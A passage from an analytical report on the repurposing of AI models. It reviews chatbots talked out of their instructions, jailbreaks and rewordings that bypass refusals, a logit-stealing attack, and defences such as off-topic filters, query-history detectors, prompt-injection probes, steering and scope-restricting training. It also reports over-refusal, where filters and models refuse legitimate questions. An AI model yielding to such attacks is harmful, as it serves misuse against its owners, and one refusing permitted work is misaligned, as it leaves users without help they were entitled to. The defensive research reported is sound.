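None of these incidents involved a learned adversarial program, a soft prompt or a steering vector. In *Keep going bro, you've got this*, the security team Cisco Talos examined logs of how criminals had used AI tools, including Claude Code, Gemini and Codex, and reported no sophisticated encoding or extensive evasion. IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* quotes the team's finding that mostly the user just claimed to have permission "and the model complied". This sample of incidents and logs contains no confirmed case of any of the three techniques, but it is not a complete review of what model providers have published about abuse of their services. The clearest examples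 of a learned program on a live commercial service remain the experiments by Tsai and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, who paid for their queries and published the results.

One explanation is that attackers have no use for such methods. The program that Zhang and colleagues learned for GPT-4o did no better than a plain question. An optimised attack also needs labelled examples, many queries or a copy of the weights, while a request to Pepper needed only a sentence. A general-purpose model accepts instructions for almost any task, so a repurposer only has to get access and, sometimes, get around a refusal. Optimisation is more useful against a narrow classifier, which takes no instructions, but the computation stolen from one is worth very little.

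The other explanation is that such attacks happen and nobody reports them. Suppose that n attacks of some kind take place in a year, and that each has a probability d of becoming public. If the attacks are independent, the probability that none becomes public is

(1 − d)ⁿ

If there had been ten attacks, each with a 30% chance of being recorded (d = 30%), the record would be empty only 3% of the time. With d = 1%, it would be empty 90% of the time after ten attacks and 37% of the time after a hundred. An empty record is therefore good evidence that frequent, clumsy attacks have not occurred, but it does little to rule out a few attacks designed to escape notice.

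These values are invented, and nobody knows the real d for attacks hidden by an output mapping. The formula is also too pessimistic for attacks that share a method, because exposing one can expose the rest. Once Meta knew about the flaw, it could search its records for resets that went through the same code and count the victims back to April. An owner who has never seen a particular output mapping has nothing comparable to search for.

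How each case came to light also suggests that d is low for quiet repurposers. ChipotlAI Max became known because its maker wanted an audience, and the Instagram takeovers became known because some of the hackers wanted to embarrass the United States. Symantec's case came to light because an attacker chose a decoy, and the flaws shown at DEF CON were found by researchers looking for rewards. A person who quietly used one company's chatbot for one private task would probably not have been discovered in any of these ways.

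Companies can also choose whether to disclose much of this misuse. Meta's count of victims became public through letters to state attorneys general about a personal data breach. A chatbot that writes Python for strangers exposes nobody's data, so its owner has less reason to announce the misuse. Problems that researchers report can also go unannounced. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire say that most security teams would treat basic misuse of chat transcripts as informational only, and Google's Chrome programme marked one of their findings "Won't Fix".

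Outsiders did the repurposing in all of these cases. Nobody caught a supplier who had planted a hijacking task, or an owner using an approved model for something a regulator had not approved. The lack of recorded cases of misuse by owners is almost no evidence that it doesn't happen, because decoys and bug rewards would not reveal it, and the owner keeps the logs and writes the disclosures.

Outsiders may change their methods as companies improve their defences. Pepper's users had no need to hide the code, because nothing stopped Pepper from printing it. If a company began to block answers that contain code, some users would give up, but others would have a practical reason to disguise the code as an ordinary conversation about food.

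## Tests of methods that detect or prevent repurposing

### Single outputs

A company that wants to stop customers from using its chatbot to write code can check each answer before the customer sees it. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes an assistant for railway engineers that does this. The software first converts the question and the railway documents it has retrieved into embeddings and measures how similar they are. It rejects the question if the average similarity is below 0.3, where 1 means that two embeddings point the same way. It then checks the finished answer, with a threshold of 0.5. A computer program unrelated to railways would presumably fail this second check, since it has little in common with a railway manual.

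A monitor would miss any answer that looks normal. Suppose the wildlife charity flagged every query its model labeled "shark". With the frequencies assumed earlier, the model gives that label to one in fifty of the visitors' pictures and one in ten of the stranger's digits. If the stranger sent 1% of all queries, about 95% of the flagged queries would come from innocent visitors. Free text gives a monitor more to examine, but when Si and colleagues tried a filter for odd wording, it flagged about half of the ordinary sentences.

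### Single inputs

Input filters for chatbots usually check whether a question is on-topic. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) built such a filter for a JPMorgan chatbot that answers questions about a cash-management product. They had plenty of ordinary questions to train it on but few off-topic ones, so they generated some with a language model. Another model was given pairs of one real and one generated question, predicted which was generated, and output reasons for its choice. The researchers' software used those reasons to improve the instructions for generating questions. The researchers then trained Gemma 3 1B, a model small enough to run cheaply on every query, on 250 real and 250 generated questions.

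The test used 200 real questions, and people had marked 46 of them as off-topic. Macro F1 is the average of two scores, one for on-topic questions and one for off-topic questions. Misses and false alarms both lower each score. The last row is a calculation for comparison.

| Filter | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, trained | 76% | 0.66 |
| Nomic, a small embedding model, trained | 73% | 0.54 |
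| GPT-5.2, with written instructions | 72% | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 1B, untrained | 77% | 0.44 |
| No filter, so every question passes | 77% | 0.44 |

The trained filter did slightly worse than no filter if judged by accuracy alone. Its two scores imply that it caught about 22 of the 46 off-topic questions and wrongly flagged about 24 of the 154 others. GPT-5.2 caught about two and wrongly flagged about 12. GPT-5.2 is a capable model, so such a poor result may be due to its instructions, which another language model had written.

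The same method worked much better against prompt injection in another JPMorgan application, a search engine for financial reports, where it correctly classified about 95% of 581 real queries. Lakara and colleagues note that a bank may want to count requests for code as prompt injection. A filter might therefore stop requests like those Chipotle's chatbot attracted if the owner describes them specifically, even if a general test for "off-topic" requests works badly.

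The owner can also leave the decision to the chatbot's own model. Lei and colleagues, whose 21 single-purpose assistants were described at the start, tested six commercial models as well as the downloadable ones. They also measured how often each model answered legitimate questions. The table shows five of the six commercial models. Newer models have since replaced all five.

| Model | On-topic questions answered | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
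|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |

The two best models rarely answered disguised questions or refused legitimate ones. GPT-4o mini refused most disguised questions but also a third of the legitimate ones, which few companies would accept. High scores on this test don't guarantee that a model will resist a determined user, since the researchers got ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer an off-topic coding question by rewording it further.

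Lei and colleagues then tried a simple remedy, following each customer's message with a sentence telling the model to ignore the text above and return to its system prompt.

| Model | Disguised questions refused, before → after | On-topic questions answered, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4% → 85% | 99.6% → 98.3% |
| Qwen-3 30B | 24% → 97% | 85% → 86% |
| GPT-5 | 63% → 73% | 99% → 98% |
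| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 37% → 94% | 97% → 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18% → 69% | 74% → 37% |

The sentence made the assistant refuse hardly any of its proper work on Llama and Qwen, but a large share of it on Gemini Flash-Lite and Gemma. An owner would have to measure both effects on the model in use.

A single failure can also weaken later refusals. Llama 3.3, acting as a human-resources assistant, normally refused 69% of disguised questions, but only 3% immediately after it had answered one. Its refusal rate for plain off-topic questions fell from nearly 100% to 53%. A test that starts a fresh conversation for every question would miss this effect.

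### Query history

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) introduced stateful detection, which compares each query with earlier ones from the same account, to catch people preparing adversarial examples. An attacker without the weights has to send many slightly different versions of one picture to learn how the classifier responds. Each version may look harmless on its own, but an ordinary customer seldom sends thousands of near-copies.

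Adversarial reprogramming through a black-box service involves the same kind of search, so Zheng, Feng and colleagues, who also developed the gradient-alignment theory, tested whether the detector would work against it. In *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022), they attacked two ImageNet networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to try to make them grade diabetic eye damage and classify skin lesions. The only earlier defence against reprogramming that they knew of, which randomises the network while it runs, had been tested only against white-box attacks.

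For each new picture x, a small network, the similarity encoder, calculates a list of 256 numbers, G(x). The researchers trained it on pairs of ImageNet photographs to give similar lists to pictures of the same class and different lists to pictures of different classes. The detector finds the k = 50 nearest earlier queries, x₁ to x₅₀, and averages their distances from the new one:

d(x) = (1/50) Σᵢ ‖G(x) − G(xᵢ)‖

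If d(x) is below a threshold ρ, the detector flags the query and the owner blocks the account. Zheng and colleagues set ρ so that the detector would flag only 0.1% of ordinary ImageNet photographs arriving in random order. After each detection they emptied the memory, as if the attacker had opened a new account.

The detector needs 50 stored queries before it can judge the next one, so it can flag an attacker at most once every 51 queries. For D detections in Q queries, the share of the possible maximum is

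51 × D / Q

In the best case, the detector made 980 detections in 51,480 queries, so each account lasted 52.5 queries on average, barely more than the minimum of 51. Dividing the minimum by the average gives 51 × 980 / 51,480 = 97.1%, which is not the share of queries flagged. Here are that case and five others, the last two of which used a surrogate model.

| Target and new task | Queries | Detections | Share of maximum | Accuracy on new task |
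|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, skin lesions | 51,480 | 980 | 97.1% | 79.7% |
| ResNet-50, skin lesions | 51,480 | 973 | 96.4% | 79.1% |
| AlexNet, eye damage | 134,400 | 2,266 | 86.0% | 79.3% |
| ResNet-50, eye damage | 110,400 | 1,794 | 82.9% | 76.6% |
| AlexNet, skin lesions, with surrogate | 4,680 | 78 | 85.0% | 78.7% |
| ResNet-50, skin lesions, with surrogate | 4,680 | 73 | 79.6% | 75.9% |

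Without a surrogate, the share ranged from 83% to 97%. The encoder was only 63% to 64% accurate in its own test, so the detector does not seem to need a precise measure of similarity.

The black-box attack is worth defending against because attackers lose little accuracy by working without the model's weights. It was 0.33 to 5.75 percentage points less accurate than the white-box attack, and at most 1.81 points less accurate when the attacker had enough training pictures.

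An attacker can use fewer queries by learning the program on a surrogate model first and using the target only to refine it. For skin lesions, this cut the queries from 51,480 to 4,680 with similar accuracy. The detector still detected the attack 73 to 78 times, so the attacker would have needed dozens of accounts instead of nearly a thousand. If each account requires a new phone number or credit card, needing dozens may deter someone who wants free computing, but it is less likely to deter someone with money and a specific use in mind.

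The query counts may be too low. They equal one pass over the 780 test pictures at 66 queries each, or 51,480 queries. But the paper describes training on 7,800 pictures in ten passes, which would take about 5 million queries at 66 per picture. If the detection rate stayed the same, the attacker would need about a hundred times as many accounts.

Zheng and colleagues gave the detector unlimited memory, whereas a real service would eventually have to discard old queries. They also did not test an attacker who knew about the detector and adapted to it. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues found in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) that adaptive attackers can weaken this kind of detection, though they need extra resources to do so.

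The experiments also don't cover use of the finished program, because all the queries in the table come from preparing or refining it. Chen and colleagues point out that stateful detection can't catch an attack prepared entirely offline. Later queries put a different picture inside the same frame each time, and the experiments don't measure whether the encoder would still place such queries close together.

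To detect an attacker who spreads queries over many accounts, an owner can compare each query with those from all accounts. This might produce more false alarms, because strangers can send similar pictures. Eykholt and colleagues tested for this with Blacklight, another stateful detector, and found no false matches among 10,000 small photographs, 117,577 pictures of landmarks or 4,890 spoken commands. A live service would be a harder test, since real customers sometimes upload the same file twice.

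### False alarms

An owner who wants fewer false alarms has to accept a lower limit on detection. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved this for a broad class of detectors. Let a be the false-alarm rate, meaning the chance that two ordinary queries end up within ρ of each other after encoding. Let M be the average distance between two ordinary queries before encoding, and suppose the encoder multiplies every distance by at least K₁ and at most K₂. A quantity with average M can exceed any value t at most a fraction M/t of the time. The threshold therefore has to satisfy

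ρ ≤ K₂M / (1 − a)

If an attacker's query differs from an earlier one by δ, the detector can flag it only if K₁‖δ‖ is no larger than ρ. Combining the two conditions gives

detection rate ≤ Pr(‖δ‖ ≤ (K₂/K₁) × M / (1 − a))

Lowering a makes the right-hand side smaller, but only slightly at realistic rates. Reducing false alarms from 1% to 0.1% changes M / (1 − a) by less than 1%. The proof therefore shows the direction of the trade-off but not that it is steep. Hooda and colleagues also measured the trade-off for two existing detectors, on up to a million images, and found that a higher detection rate always came with more false alarms.

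Even a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly wrong flags when misuse is rare. Suppose a service receives a million queries, of which 100 are malicious, and its detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

- Malicious queries flagged: 100 × 0.9 = 90
- Ordinary queries flagged: 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Share of flags that are right: 90 / 1,090 ≈ 8%

If each flag fell on a different account, an owner who blocked every flagged account would block about eleven innocent customers for each attacker's query caught. For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. About half of the JPMorgan filter's flags were right, but only because nearly a quarter of its test questions were off-topic. If 100 queries in a million were bad, the filter would correctly flag about 48 queries and wrongly flag about 156,000.

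Waiting for repeated alarms helps if false alarms are independent. A customer who sends 100 unrelated queries then has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, but only a 0.5% chance of two or more. The attackers in the experiments without a surrogate would have set off an alarm every 53 to 62 queries. But false alarms are not independent for a customer whose legitimate work is repetitive, as it often is in applications built on language models.

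Such an application normally sends the same system prompt with every request. If the prompt has 500 words and the customer's question has 20, any two requests are at least 96% identical. In a long conversation, the software often resends everything said so far with each new message. A company that sorts its e-mails with a language model puts each one into the same template, perhaps thousands of times a day. A detector that compared whole requests would flag all of these. The owner could compare only the parts that customers write, but many of those would also be alike. For example, a delivery company's customers use much the same words to ask where their parcels are.

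Requests that misuse a chatbot may vary. Someone who uses a restaurant's chatbot for programming help might ask for a sorting routine, then a web page, then help with an error message, and these requests are less alike than two burrito orders. Stateful detection suits reprogrammed image classifiers because the attacker has to find the program by trial and error. Someone who can repurpose a chatbot with an ordinary sentence does not need that search. The experiments with Zheng and colleagues' detector and its predecessor used only images, and Eykholt and colleagues added speech but not text.

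### Activations

The owner of a language model can also examine its internal activations. In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) tested whether these activations show that a model has taken on a new task while reading a document. They aimed to detect prompt injection through such documents.

Their method records the activations at the last token twice, once after the model has read the user's request and again after it has also read the document. It then subtracts:

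Δ = h(request and document) − h(request)

A simple linear classifier, or probe, learns to distinguish the Δ of clean documents from the Δ of documents containing a planted instruction. The researchers trained it on harmless instructions, such as trivia questions, and tested it on instructions it had not seen, including malicious requests and jailbreaks. The probe does not change the model's weights, so it does not make the model's answers worse, but the extra reading takes some computation.

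The results are reported as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen planted document gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On six models with 3.8 billion to 70 billion weights, the best probes reached at least 0.99. One test on Phi-3 3.8B checked whether probes could distinguish an instruction from a mere mention of a question. The planted documents contained an instruction to answer a question, while the clean ones contained the same question and its answer as part of the text. A probe on the middle or later layers still scored about 0.99, but one on the first layer scored only 0.62.

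A private Microsoft collection of about 13,000 examples was harder. It included long documents, several languages, code and subtly worded instructions. The probe for the 14-billion-weight Phi-3 model scored 0.934 on it, while a commercial classifier trained on similar data scored 0.959. After retraining on such data, the probe scored 0.989.

A detector with an AUC of 0.99 can still raise too many false alarms. Suppose 1% of clean documents score higher than every planted one, and the other 99% score lower than every planted one. The AUC is then 0.99, but any threshold that catches a planted document also flags that 1%, or about 10,000 false alarms in a million documents. An owner would need the false-alarm rate at a chosen threshold, measured on the application's own documents.

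The probe also works only if the user can be trusted. Abdelnabi and colleagues treat whatever the user asks for as the legitimate task and look for a departure from it, so when a customer asks a restaurant's chatbot for Python, the probe has no departure to find. A probe might instead start from the developer's system prompt and look for a change when the customer's message arrives. But a customer's message is supposed to contain instructions, so the probe would have to distinguish permitted instructions from forbidden ones. This is the same problem as detecting off-topic requests, and these experiments did not test whether a probe can do it.

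A model's owner can change its activations as well as read them, as Yan and colleagues did to suppress a malicious steering plugin. Lei and colleagues ran a model under an assistant's real system prompt and under an inverted one that told it to reject its proper work and accept everything else, then calculated a steering vector from the difference in activations. For a banking assistant built on Qwen3 4B, steering raised refusals of disguised off-topic questions from 24% to 45% but lowered the share of legitimate questions answered from 97% to 91%. For a medical scheduling assistant built on Ministral 8B, refusals rose from 0% to 39%, and legitimate answers fell from 77% to 65%. Lei and colleagues had to search for the best layer and steering strength in each case.

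*Steering to Say No* (2026) applies steering to models that accept images as well as text. Its method refused more out-of-scope questions than the alternatives in most tests, and a system prompt alone produced almost no refusals in some tests. The method still involved a trade-off between refusing out-of-scope questions and answering those within scope.

### Training a model to do only its assigned task

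A developer can also train the model itself to refuse everything outside its job. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, compared several ways to do this on models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They trained each model to accept some tasks, such as judging the mood of a review or summarising an article, and reject others, then tested it on tasks from neither group. Most experiments used 2,048 examples each of work to accept and work to reject.

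The simplest training method, supervised fine-tuning, teaches the model to give the correct answer to an assigned task and to reply "I cannot answer that" to anything else. A different method, Circuit Breakers, acts on the activations. It changes the weights so that the activations for assigned tasks stay close to their old values, while those for other tasks become perpendicular to what they were. For an unwanted request x, the training minimises

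max(0, cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the old and new activations for x. Once the angle reaches 90 degrees, the later layers no longer receive the pattern from which they used to produce an answer, and generation breaks down.

The table gives the average results for two sets of assigned tasks. The researchers counted rejections by looking for stock phrases and for the broken output that Circuit Breakers produces.

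| Assigned tasks | Method | Assigned requests rejected | Unwanted tasks seen in training, rejected | Unseen tasks, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification and generation | System prompt only | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Classification and generation | Circuit Breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Maths and programming | System prompt only | 16% | 33% | 28% |
| Maths and programming | Circuit Breakers | 16% | 100% | 96% |

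Circuit Breakers therefore rejected many more unwanted requests than the system prompt without interfering more with assigned work, though both methods wrongly rejected a noticeable share of it. The 79% is an average over results that varied widely, and the method is sensitive to its training settings. Fine-tuning did best when the training included many kinds of unwanted request, while Circuit Breakers did better when it included few. Applying one after the other often kept the advantages of both.

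Fine-tuning can also improve a model's performance on its assigned work. In the classification and generation experiment, it raised the average score on those tasks from 0.25 to 0.46. A company that already plans to fine-tune a model for one job could therefore add examples of unwanted requests with little extra work. Each fine-tuned model is for one job only, so a company with 20 different assistants would have to train and maintain 20 versions, or at least 20 sets of added weights.

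These methods train a model to withhold abilities it may still have. Schwinn and colleagues showed that someone with the weights can use learned vectors to overcome refusals and recover facts the model was trained to forget. Training a model to refuse may therefore be adequate for a service that accepts only text, but it gives less protection once outsiders can download the model. Ghorbel and colleagues used meta-unlearning and compression to try to limit the abilities themselves, with mixed results. None of this training has a clear target in a general-purpose assistant, because its owner wants it to handle almost any request.

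### Identifying a stolen copy

*UniReFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for owners to prove where a model came from after someone has stolen it and adapted it to a new task. In the paper's scenario, a thief copies a vision model, keeps the early layers (which contain most of what the model has learned), replaces the final layers and briefly retrains the result. For instance, a classifier that names the animal in a photograph might become a model that outlines each animal. This is a broader sense of repurposing than the one used elsewhere in this report, because the thief changes the weights.

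Older fingerprinting methods send special pictures to a suspect model and check whether it returns the same labels as the original. They fail if the suspect returns outlines or boxes instead of labels. Geng and colleagues compare only which kinds of object each model reports. They prepare ten groups of ten pictures and adjust the pixels so that the original model finds the same objects in every picture of a group, while independently trained models disagree about them. The owner, who needs only black-box access to the suspect, sends it these pictures and converts its answers into lists of objects. If the lists within each group agree closely, the suspect is likely to be a copy.

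The researchers tested all six changes of task among classification, object detection and outlining, on three image datasets. In each of the 18 cases, they compared 50 repurposed copies with 50 independent models. The AUC was above 0.8 in every case and at least 0.97 in 13 of them. When the thief also removed some connections from the copied layers before adapting the model, the AUC fell to between 0.74 and 0.79 in some cases.

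Distillation, in which the thief trains a fresh model to imitate the stolen one, was a bigger problem. In tests where the task stayed the same, the AUC after distillation was between 0.45 and 0.56 for classifiers, about the same as guessing, and between 0.26 and nearly 1 for models that draw outlines. A negative result therefore doesn't clear a suspect, and an owner making an accusation would want other evidence too.

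Fingerprinting cannot reveal misuse of a live service, because the model on the owner's server is the original and will always match. The wildlife charity could use a fingerprint to show that another website runs a copy of its classifier, but not to detect a stranger sending framed digits to the original.

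## Access controls, usage policies and law

An owner who can't reliably detect repurposing can still make it harder or forbid it. Restrictions on what a service accepts and returns affect only outsiders. Usage policies bind the people who agree to them. An owner who repurposes its own model answers mainly to regulators.

### What the service accepts and returns

A classifier that returns one of K labels gives its user at most log₂ K bits of information per query. For the wildlife charity's ten animals, that is 3.3 bits, just enough to identify a digit. Ten logits of 16 bits each could carry up to 160 bits. Returning only the label would block attacks that depend on scores, such as Cerreta and Costa's search, but it would not stop the digit reader, because the ten labels can stand for the ten digits. It would also remove scores that the charity's volunteers might use to pick out doubtful photographs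 for an expert to check.

Other restrictions involve similar exchanges:

| Restriction | What it makes harder | What remains possible | Who loses by it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels without scores | Reading a second task from the scores | Attacks that need only labels | Customers who look for doubtful cases |
| Text without embeddings | Soft prompts sent by customers | Requests in ordinary words | Customers whose privacy tools produce embeddings |
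| No access to activations | Steering by customers | Text that imitates a steering vector | Outside auditors and researchers |
| Signed components only | Replacing a trusted file | A malicious file from its own publisher | Operators who use unsigned files that hobbyists share |
| Query limit per account | Searches by trial and error | Extra accounts, surrogate models, plain requests | Customers with large legitimate jobs |

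Tsai and colleagues used 24,000 queries to reprogram Clarifai's nudity filter. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day per account, the same search would take 24 days on one account or one day on 24 accounts. The limit would also make the finished program less useful, because classifying a million pictures on one account would take almost three years. It would not stop Zhang and colleagues' later method, which sent the service 160 pictures, or someone who asks a restaurant's chatbot for a Python program.

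OpenAI narrowed its interface after outside research in 2024. Its service returned the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens, and it also let customers add a number of their choice to any token's logit. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this second function to push one token after another into the visible list until they had recovered all the logits. A language model computes its logits as

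z = Wh

where h is the last inner vector, with H numbers, and W is a fixed matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. However many queries a customer sends, every z lies in the same H-dimensional space. A little over H of them therefore reveal H, and also W, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. For less than $20, Carlini and colleagues recovered this matrix for two of OpenAI's older models and found that H was 1,024 in one and 2,048 in the other. OpenAI and Google changed their services after hearing from the researchers. OpenAI kept both functions but stopped customers from combining them in this way. The attack copied part of a model and did not repurpose one, but the remedy is relevant here because OpenAI removed a dangerous combination without withholding scores from everyone.

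A narrow interface also obstructs auditors, unless the provider makes an exception for them. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss faults they could find with the weights and activations. Several tests described earlier support their argument. Abdelnabi and colleagues' probes need activations, and finding the altered row that Yang and colleagues planted in an embedding table requires the table. Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards so that auditors can examine a model with little risk of leaking it. They also ask for "outside-the-box" access, which includes documentation and deployment details. An inspector looking for a second program that reads a camera system's activations would need that outside access most.

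### One model with two sets of safeguards

A provider can also offer different permissions to different customers. Anthropic released one underlying model under two names on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable 5.2 is available to all users and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. A request to write an exploit can therefore be ordinary use from one account and forbidden from another, although the same weights would process both. For security work, Anthropic adjusts the safeguards by tier and keeps some prohibitions for everyone, although Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, describes Mythos as having no such safeguards.

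Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the tiers as they stood in October 2026:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Up to 25 |

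An individual applicant shows a physical identity document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its registration number and describes its work. For the two higher tiers, it must also attest that it has background checks and controls on outgoing network traffic. Anthropic is also phasing out long-lived API keys in the programme, and from 15 December 2026 even the Defense tier will not accept them. A thief with such a key could use the verified account without passing the identity check.

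The rules for serving other people are stricter. An approved security firm can use the model for its clients if its own staff operate it and clients receive only finished work that staff have reviewed. It can also apply to sell a defensive product whose users neither direct the model nor see its raw output. As of October, Anthropic was not yet accepting applications for products in which customers can prompt the model. Strangers turned a product of this kind at Chipotle into a coding assistant, so this rule removes the easiest form of repurposing altogether, but it also forbids most chatbots.

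OpenAI has opened its comparable scheme to more people. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that in April 2026 OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, when only about 40 organisations had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". The scheme is now called Daybreak Access and has a Blue and a Red tier. OpenAI decides each application on identity, risk and intended use, among other things. Individual members must pass a government ID check, and since 1 September they have had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey or return to ordinary access, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports.

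Checks like these make extra accounts much harder to get. Even an attacker with a surrogate model would have to borrow passports from more than 70 people to evade Zheng and colleagues' query-history detector.

They also exclude some of the people they are meant to admit. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher describes getting into Anthropic's programme at once but failing OpenAI's, even though the identity check had succeeded. One complaint is not enough to estimate the error rate. Anthropic's own changes are better evidence that safeguards can be too strict. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that when Fable 5 appeared in June 2026, it could block questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and hand them to an older model, which Anthropic said happened in under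 5% of sessions. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August because they had caught too many legitimate questions. Anthropic continued to block dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted US export controls, and that the model returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The figure applies only to that one known technique. Anthropic responded by judging requests more strictly but did not narrow the interface.

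Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares identity checks for AI with banks' duty to know their customers. US law made banks liable for what malicious customers did with their money, and wilful blindness was no defence. The comparison partly supports sceptics of identity checks, because a bank that has seen a customer's passport still has to watch the transactions. A model provider likewise has to monitor use after checking identity, but an output mapping can make the exchanges it sees uninformative. Identity checks also do not cover visitors to a shop's chatbot, who usually have no account.

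### Purposes and methods in usage policies

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version that took effect on 20 November, mostly forbid particular purposes. Customers may not use the company's services to break into other people's systems, build facial recognition databases without consent, identify people remotely in public in real time, or infer sensitive attributes from biometric data. A smaller group of rules concerns methods, banning "circumventing our safeguards", "unsolicited safety testing" and attempts to extract the model's protected reasoning.

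These rules cover some of the cases in the previous sections but not others. The attackers who sent a burglary plan to Symantec's decoy would have broken the rule about other people's systems. Sorting faces by ethnicity is also forbidden, whatever labels are used for the output. But writing Python is permitted, even with a chatbot that is meant to take food orders. A visitor who talks such a chatbot out of its instructions is getting around the restaurant's safeguards, and OpenAI's rule mentions only "our" safeguards. The policy doesn't forbid coded inputs or outputs as such, so a customer who uses a private output mapping for a permitted task breaks no rule.

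OpenAI has much more detailed rules for one kind of secondary use, training other models. Customers may not use its models to produce training data, including labels, scores and rankings, for a model meant as a substitute for OpenAI's own. It is debatable whether this covers the small satellite-image classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained on GPT-4o's answers, because the classifier replaced GPT-4o for only one task.

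Other providers have also mixed the two kinds of rule. Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy banned jailbreaking without permission and creating several accounts to avoid detection. Google's December 2024 policy on generative AI prohibited circumventing safety filters, alongside a list of harmful purposes. The ban on multiple accounts helps an owner who compares queries, because a customer who spreads a search over 50 accounts breaks it even if nobody can work out what the search is for.

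A rule about purposes still applies when techniques change, but enforcing it requires discovering the purpose, which covert repurposing hides. Rules about methods are easier to check against a log, but they cover only methods the provider thought of, and they also restrict researchers. Tsai and colleagues did not lie to Clarifai and paid for every query, yet a similar experiment on OpenAI's service today could count as unsolicited safety testing. OpenAI can approve exceptions case by case, but this helps a researcher only if the company wants the result.

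### Who answers for off-task use, and on what evidence

Suppose a shop builds its assistant on OpenAI's service and a visitor gets the assistant to write a phishing email. OpenAI's *Business Terms* make the usage policies part of its contract with the shop, so OpenAI can hold the shop to them even though the visitor wrote the request. The shop can block the visitor or invoke its own website's terms, but it may know only the visitor's internet address.

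Since November, OpenAI has also required prior approval for any platform that gives third parties direct access to its models. A company does not need approval just for using an OpenAI model in its application. A chatbot that answers any question does not fit clearly into either category, because its owner built a narrow application but visitors with a tool like ChipotlAI Max can use it as though they had direct access.

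Providers' terms let them act on suspicion. OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary, and customers can appeal. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access to its security programme at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Neither company has to prove what the customer was doing. This helps against covert repurposing, where the proof may be a table on the repurposer's own computer, but a customer with odd, repetitive and legitimate traffic could lose a service because of a false alarm. A court would require more evidence. The charity would probably need the framed pictures or the stranger's key to the labels to show that the stranger used its classifier to read forms.

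Data retention also has drawbacks for legitimate users. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it required all traffic to be retained for 30 days, and Forrester warned that this brought potential government visibility alongside safety monitoring. Customers complained, and in September Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) listed data retention among the complaints that the new version began to address. The security programme still normally requires retention, but organisations with an exemption can do without it for internal work. Anthropic is also preparing to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control.

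An owner who only wants to compare queries could delete the pictures and keep a list of numbers for each query. Zheng and colleagues' detector, for instance, compares lists of 256 numbers. At four bytes per number, the lists for a million queries take up about a gigabyte. Deleting the pictures reduces the exposure but doesn't end it, since Song and Shmatikov identified people from the numbers inside a gender classifier. It also destroys evidence, because nobody could look at the pictures after an alarm.

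### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the law that deals most directly with changes of purpose. Article 3 defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, as specified in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name, according to the definitions in Future of Life Institute's *Article 25*. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system. The legal test is what the provider says the system is for, which can differ from the task the model was trained for. Ghorbel and colleagues instead describe the Act as ranking systems by that training task.

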